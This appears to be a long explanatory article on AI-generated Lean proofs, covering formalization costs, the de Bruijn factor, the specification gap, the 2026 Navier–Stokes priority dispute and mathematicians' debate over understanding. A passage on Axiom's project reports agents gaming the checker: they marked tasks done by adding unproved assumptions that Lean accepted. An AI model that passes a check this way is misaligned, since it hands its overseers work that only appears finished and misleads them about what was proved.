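Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng gave his agents hardly any mathematical help. For example, one of his instructions was to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done. The project succeeded after Peng moved it to Prove2Me, a platform he and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. It maps which theorems depend on which, so that agents can choose what to prove next. It also stores statements separately from proofs, so that Lean has less to recompile, and describes each theorem in English so that agents can find and reuse it. People had therefore put a good deal of work into the project before the 11 days began.

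Axiom's staff were much busier. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors. If all of them worked eight hours a day for 24 days, they spent about 6,000 hours, or one two-thousandth of what Cook's method predicts for people working without AI. This estimate comes closest to comparing human labour with and without AI, but it leaves out computing costs and the work of earlier projects. About 1.2 million of Axiom's lines came from one of those projects, Qiuzhen-CFSG, which appears to be the Tsinghua group's.

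A Chinese account, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), describes what those people had to do. They began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which agents took from a shared list. Early on, agents kept finishing tasks by adding an assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepted these proofs because each conclusion followed from its assumption, but they did not prove the intended theorems. Axiom deleted tens of thousands of lines that depended on them. On 13 October, dozens of agents wrote code all day and completed only one milestone. The staff then broke the remaining problems into smaller pieces and made the agents explain how the pieces would fit together.

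Some of the work was new mathematics. The published 1986 proof of one key step depended on a false assertion, to which Axiom found counterexamples (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). The step was still true, and Axiom proved it another way after consulting the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. In all, Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published literature. An estimate in hours per page doesn't account for this kind of repair, because it treats formalization as writing out a correct argument in more detail.

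The two sphere-packing proofs show how much preparation can matter. Maryna Viazovska solved the 8-dimensional problem in 2016. Sidharth Hariharan and others spent two years preparing a Lean version, dividing the proof into small tasks for volunteers, before Math, Inc.'s system, Gauss, unexpectedly produced the whole formal proof. Part of the credit therefore belongs to them. For the 24-dimensional proof, however, the company said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that it gave Gauss only the paper. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. added that Lean still lacks the basic definitions and theorems in many areas of mathematics, and that his company could not yet formalize proofs there.

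In the cheapest example, an experiment at Anthropic, researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary written proof. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a pioneer of computer-checked mathematics, who believed that the ratio stays constant as a formalization grows. Barendregt and Wiedijk compared the size of the formal file with that of the LaTeX file used to typeset the written proof, and put the factor at about 4.

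The recent projects report pages and lines rather than file sizes, so any calculation is rough. Counting 50 lines of text to a page gives:

| Project | Lines of code per page | Approximate factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua, four theorems | 960 | 19 |
| Axiom, finite simple groups | 2,900 | 57 |
| Anthropic, Fermat, using Wiles's 129 pages | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Anthropic, Fermat, if the agents covered 3,000 pages | 4,300 | 87 |

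The Fermat rows show that the factor depends heavily on which pages one counts. OpenAI's published figures are not enough to calculate it for Navier–Stokes, but anyone who downloads the repository can count the lines.

Even so, all these factors are far above 4. The subject may be part of the reason. Lance Fortnow suspects that the factor is very large in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity reports factors of around 1,000 for some AI-assisted work on Turing machines. Another reader, who maintains a library of such proofs, finds that AI authorship affects the size of the code much more than the subject does. People who type every line have a strong reason to look for a short proof, and AI agents mostly don't.

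As a result, the cost per line has fallen much further than the cost per page. In 2005, formalizing a textbook page took a person 40 hours and produced about 200 lines, assuming a factor of 4, so each line took about 12 minutes. At The Next Web's price, a line of the Fermat proof cost about 2 cents.

Longer code also takes longer to compile, and Buzzard found that the Fermat proof takes nearly 20 times as long as the whole of Mathlib. The Next Web reports that none of the proof can currently go into Mathlib. The library does not accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what people submit is poor. About 3,000 proposed changes are already open, and more than 600 of them are waiting for review. Buzzard's own project has a grant of £1 million over five years, which makes $300,000 look cheap. But part of the grant pays for number theory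 that meets Mathlib's standards and a guide to the modern proof for human readers, neither of which Anthropic's agents produced.

### Uses outside mathematics

Cook expects cheaper proofs to matter well beyond mathematics. A company could prove that its security policies don't contradict each other and that, under stated assumptions, they achieve their purpose. A developer could prove that a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, never creates a liability above a certain limit. Engineers could prove that a critical algorithm is correct. Cook thinks such problems are easier than research mathematics and that their return on investment is easier to calculate. He already uses AI to write formal proofs that check his blog posts, which he would never do if each proof cost him a week's salary.

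Some of this already happens with simpler tools. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions that Amazon's cloud service runs automatic solvers a billion times a day as part of the security controls for its file storage. Nobody has to write a proof for these solvers, but they only handle questions in a simple logical language. Lean can express almost any property of a program, but until recently an expert had to write the proof by hand. One of Cook's readers points out that Google and Amazon have used formal methods for more than a decade, mostly to hunt for bugs rather than to prove whole systems correct. Making Lean proofs easier to produce would help most with properties too complicated for the automatic solvers.

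Another reader objects that the expensive part of such work is deciding what to require of a program, rather than proving that the program meets those requirements. The reader calls this the specification gap. Barendregt and Wiedijk noted the same difficulty in 2005, writing that it is often hard to know exactly what one wants from a piece of software. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, likewise traces quality to careful specification and design, with the proof guaranteeing that the design meets the specification.

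Cook's example of a liability cap shows how easily this goes wrong. Suppose an insurer wants to limit its losses to a million dollars and asks for a verified contract:

```lean
def payout (claim : Nat) : Nat := min claim 1000000

theorem capped (claim : Nat) : payout claim ≤ 1000000 :=
  Nat.min_le_right claim 1000000
```

The contract pays each claim up to a million dollars, and Lean confirms that no payout exceeds a million. But two claims of $800,000 cost the insurer $1.6 million, and the insurer meant to limit the total. A cheaper or longer proof of the same theorem would not reveal this mistake. Someone has to notice that the theorem's statement doesn't account for a second claim.

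The reader who raised the objection also thinks that cheap proofs narrow the gap in practice, because people can revise a statement and try again. If the insurer asked an AI system to prove that all payouts together stay below a million dollars, the system would fail and would find the two claims of $800,000 as a counterexample within minutes. But the insurer has to think of asking for that proof. For Navier–Stokes, Fefferman had already written the specification, and mathematicians had studied it for more than two decades. A company that wants to verify its security policies usually has to write its own specification.

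## How did the Lean proof affect priority and acceptance?

Just before midnight on 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published Lean-checked proofs that three related systems of fluid equations can blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI announced its own Lean proof about 12 hours later. Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a fourth result, on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, because its Lean check was unfinished.

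### The results and the dates

The three published results extend the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced singularities with badly behaved forces. They concern:

- the incompressible porous media equation, which describes fluid seeping through a material such as sand
- the Boussinesq equations, for a fluid whose lighter parts rise and heavier parts sink
- the Euler equations in three dimensions

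The unfinished result was about the hypo-dissipative Navier–Stokes equations, in which viscosity acts less strongly on fine detail, so small, violent motions survive more easily. Ordinary viscosity damps a wave of frequency k at a rate of νk², while the hypo-dissipative rate is νk^(2α), with α below 1. If the wavelength shrinks to a tenth, ordinary damping becomes 100 times as fast, but with α = 1/2 it becomes only 10 times as fast. Quanta Magazine described the hypo-dissipative equations as a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

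Each side has given its own dates:

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Find the proof for forced Euler | |
| 22 August | Verify it in Lean | |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours and starts its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI, who replies | |
| 5 September | | Agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster hears of OpenAI's result | Finishes the Lean proof and contacts the pair |
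| 7 September | Publish three results at 11:58 p.m. in New York | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its paper and code |

Only the releases on 7 and 8 September were public, so outsiders have to take each side's word for the earlier dates.

OpenAI recognizes Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on forced Euler. Zero is a smooth force, so OpenAI's theorem about unforced Euler flow also implies that some smoothly forced Euler flow breaks down. The pair's priority therefore depends on timing. They published first, and by their own account they had a complete Lean check ten days before OpenAI started its agents.

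The Navier–Stokes dispute is about where the ideas came from. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from the pair's work. He also asked whether their private material in Codex could have played a role, though he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used it. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out.

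A Lean proof can't settle this question because its definitions and inferences need not show what its author had read or heard. The Next Web pointed out that anyone can check the mathematics, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect how the company trained its model.

The published proofs let people compare methods. Howlett reported on 8 September, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. Lei and Ren's later comparison supports Altman on the mechanism, since the pair's singularity comes from ever finer layers and OpenAI's from a collapsing vortex. But both proofs rely on a smooth force, an approach few people were pursuing.

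A difference in mechanism also doesn't rule out a useful hint. One reader of Computational Complexity argues that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems the current tools can solve and which approach to try. A rumour can provide some of that knowledge without including any of the proof. OpenAI says its agents tried all four of Fefferman's statements, not only the two with a force.

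Both groups built on earlier work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites.

### Lean as a time-stamp

The day after the announcement, Lance Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that Lean now worked like a time-stamp, because authors could claim a theorem first and write a readable explanation of the proof later. Mathematicians normally claim a theorem by posting a paper that specialists can follow. If the paper is hard to read, the claim stays in doubt until someone works through it. With a Lean proof, authors can show that their argument is valid before they can explain it or even understand it themselves.

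For about two weeks, Buckmaster and Alpöge were trying to understand a forced Euler proof that they already knew to be correct. An AI model had produced this first proof, which Buckmaster called the most horrendous he had ever read. They verified it in Lean a week after finding it and then, as Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* describes, tried to make sense of it one step at a time.

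Buckmaster and his collaborators had not planned to use Lean to establish priority. Buckmaster says he told OpenAI on 3 September that they had decided against rushing out a Lean certificate with an unpolished paper, because he wanted people to read a mathematical argument first. After word of their progress reached OpenAI, the group published sooner than intended. Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the papers and wrote that one of them "can only be described as AI slop". Without the Lean check, few specialists would have had reason to trust that paper.

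Buckmaster and Alpöge also left out the hypo-dissipative result because it had not been checked. Buckmaster said that they believed they had it, and that a few years ago they might have announced it with a sketch of the proof. Fortnow took their decision to wait as a sign that mathematicians are changing how they publish.

Lean also made Buckmaster and Alpöge's work more credible than OpenAI's for a few hours on 8 September. OpenAI first described its result to reporters on a press call. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted this with the machine-checkable proofs that the pair had already published. OpenAI then removed this difference by publishing its own paper and code.

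A trustworthy date for a Lean proof has to come from a public record, such as a post or a repository on someone else's server. Lean checks a proof the same way whenever someone runs it, and a computer's owner can change its clock. An author who isn't ready to reveal a proof could publish a cryptographic hash of the Lean file, a short code calculated from its contents. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The hash doesn't show that the proof is correct, but once the author releases the file, anyone can confirm that it existed on the earlier date and check it in Lean.

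If mathematicians come to expect a Lean proof with every major claim, whoever can formalize fastest will have an advantage. Buckmaster and Alpöge took a week to get from their Euler proof to a Lean check, while OpenAI needed 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. The comparison is rough because the proofs were different. But OpenAI had far more computing power, and no one else could use the model that found its argument. The European Mathematical Society calls this lack of access a major problem for open science.

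### How the press described the check

News reports on 8 September mostly treated the Lean check as strong evidence. Howlett wrote in Scientific American that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. Quanta Magazine wrote that Lean in general can establish with "airtight certainty" that a statement must be true, but that people must still make sure the Lean statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove.

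Howlett's wording is more accurate about Lean itself, because its kernel had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture six weeks earlier. Quanta's addition identifies the more likely source of error. Quanta also called the result the most important proof by an AI model so far "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Two days later, the European Mathematical Society celebrated a milestone in the history of mathematics but wrote only that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

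This caution was reasonable because the organization had had only two days to study the release. Anyone could run the build command, but comparing the definitions with Fefferman's text requires a specialist who can also read Lean. A professional society may also want to know that experts understand the argument before calling a problem solved.

Scientific American raised a different doubt, which checking the code cannot resolve. Most experts state the problem without a force, so some might say that OpenAI had solved it only through a loophole. A correct proof of C meets the official terms, but it is a matter of judgment whether C is the question mathematicians most wanted to answer.

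### The Clay Institute's rules

A Lean proof does not win the million dollars by itself. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, which the institute's board adopted in 2018, set three conditions that a solution must meet before the institute will consider it:

1. A qualifying outlet, as the rules define it, has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since publication.
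3. The solution has received general acceptance in the global mathematics community.

Formal verification is not part of any of these conditions. A Lean check can help a proof gain general acceptance, but it doesn't replace publication or shorten the wait. Even if OpenAI's release on 8 September counted as publication in a qualifying outlet, the institute could not consider the proof before September 2028.

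The Clay Mathematics Institute responded within days with its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), in which it recalls presenting the seven problems in Paris in 2000. Its rules make an early verdict unlikely, and under them the institute will offer no further guidance on the procedure.

OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the million-dollar prize. The institute accepts no direct submissions, so OpenAI had no claim to file, and the prize is less than the company's estimate of the computing cost. For these reasons, The Next Web's reading of the decision is not convincing. It saw the decision as the clearest sign of how OpenAI rates its result against the formal criteria, since a company that had unambiguously solved the problem would want the money. Statement C also permits an applied force, which The Next Web suspected was the weak point. The article mixed up the two Euler results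 as well, attributing the unforced one, which OpenAI's agents had proved, to Alpöge and Buckmaster.

The prize could also go to people who did not write the final proof. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a provision under which the institute pays special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it. If it does, the institute may recognize the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend including its author in the award. theHigherGeometer reasoned that the institute can't give the prize to an AI and imagined it going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman had called the heroes of the story.

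Applying this provision requires judging which ideas were crucial, and a Lean file offers little help with that. It lists the lemmas that a theorem depends on, but doesn't distinguish a routine estimate from a decisive new idea. Someone who understands both the new proof and the earlier papers has to make that distinction.

### How mathematicians have used the result

The best evidence of acceptance so far is other mathematicians' work on the proof. Lei and Ren rewrote the whole construction, which gives readers a reason to trust the argument without relying on Lean. Their version also covers part of the paper's argument that the Lean check missed, because the code departs from the paper in at least two places.

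Cao and colleagues used OpenAI's result to prove their theorem about very small changes to the force. They took from OpenAI's construction a vortex that fits inside a small region and that they could shrink and insert into another flow. A proof of statement C alone would not have given them this vortex, because statement C is only the claim that some starting flow and force allow no smooth solution.

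Anyone continuing the work in Lean can use the main theorem as it stands, but a project like Cao and colleagues' would need the intermediate results about the vortex. Someone would have to find the right lemmas in OpenAI's code and make sure they are stated generally enough to reuse.

Neither piece of work amounts to general acceptance in the Clay Institute's sense, but specialists have now examined the construction in detail and used it for their own purposes, which is how mathematicians usually come to trust a long proof. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before this one, went through a similar process. He posted it in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians spent several years writing out the details, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010.

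### Is a correct answer enough?

On 3 September, while OpenAI's agents were still searching for a solution, the prominent mathematician Terence Tao (2026) used Navier–Stokes as an example of how AI could hold back a field. He wrote that the answer would matter little for applications, because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and can't do. He valued the problem as a source of further advances and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would "contaminate" it.

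In the fifth part of his thread, summarized in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), Tao imagined a company running the entire search internally with enormous computing power and keeping the process private. The problem would then be technically solved, but mathematics would gain almost nothing. OpenAI released more than that, publishing a full paper and the Lean code. However, its announcement included neither the prompts nor the 2.7 million messages its agents exchanged, which could show what they tried and why most of it failed.

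On 11 September Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), in which they object to AI companies using unsolved problems as benchmarks for their models. By 18 September it had more than 7,000 signatures. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) quotes a passage in which the medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal, conceptual understanding. They warn that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

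*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains the medallists' reasoning in more detail. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually meant that someone had found a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until students could learn it, sometimes decades or centuries later. The medallists complain that companies have rushed out some AI solutions without properly writing them up, identifying what is new in them or citing earlier work. They also argue that students develop research skills by working on problems, and that a ready-made answer doesn't give them those skills. They still think AI could strengthen and speed up real mathematical research.

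A Lean check doesn't address complaints that the proof taught mathematicians little, because they would apply even if everyone knew the proof was correct. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians weren't learning much from the solution. A reader of Computational Complexity wrote that OpenAI had solved the problem without advancing the science. Another asked whether Perelman had advanced science or had also just solved a problem. A third replied that Perelman introduced new techniques for controlling Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing a curved space, and that others have since used them elsewhere.

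Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist himself, agrees with much of the declaration. As a boy of about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, and he began by looking at the differences between them:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| Once more | 6, 6 |

He noticed that for nth powers this always ends in the constant n! (the product 1 · 2 · … · n), which is 6 for cubes. This did not lead him to a proof, but discovering the pattern himself later helped him understand the subject much better, which a certificate that the theorem was true would not have done.

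Gowers nevertheless refused to sign, because he doesn't accept that understanding is everyone's primary goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell the second group, which includes him, that their attitude is wrong. For mathematicians in that group, learning that a smoothly forced fluid can blow up is valuable even before anyone can explain the proof in simple terms.

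A definite answer also lets researchers stop looking for a proof that smooth forces always allow smooth solutions, and build on statement C without first mastering 166 pages. One of Fortnow's readers compares AI proofs to the Risch algorithm, a procedure for calculating integrals. The reader thinks the algorithm gives no insight into the answer, but does no harm and is exactly what people need when they only want to compute.

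Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind expects understanding to follow. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed before. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for one person to absorb. He thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's output, as it sometimes does with human work.

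Lei and Ren's rewriting supports Nguyen's view in this case, and Cao and colleagues' theorem shows that the construction has uses beyond the original question. Tao's prediction that almost nothing would be added now looks too pessimistic for Navier–Stokes. But a Millennium problem attracts far more attention than most theorems, and the medallists were warning about mass production. OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 papers. Mathematicians are unlikely to write a detailed account of each one, so many of those results may have a Lean proof long before anyone understands them.
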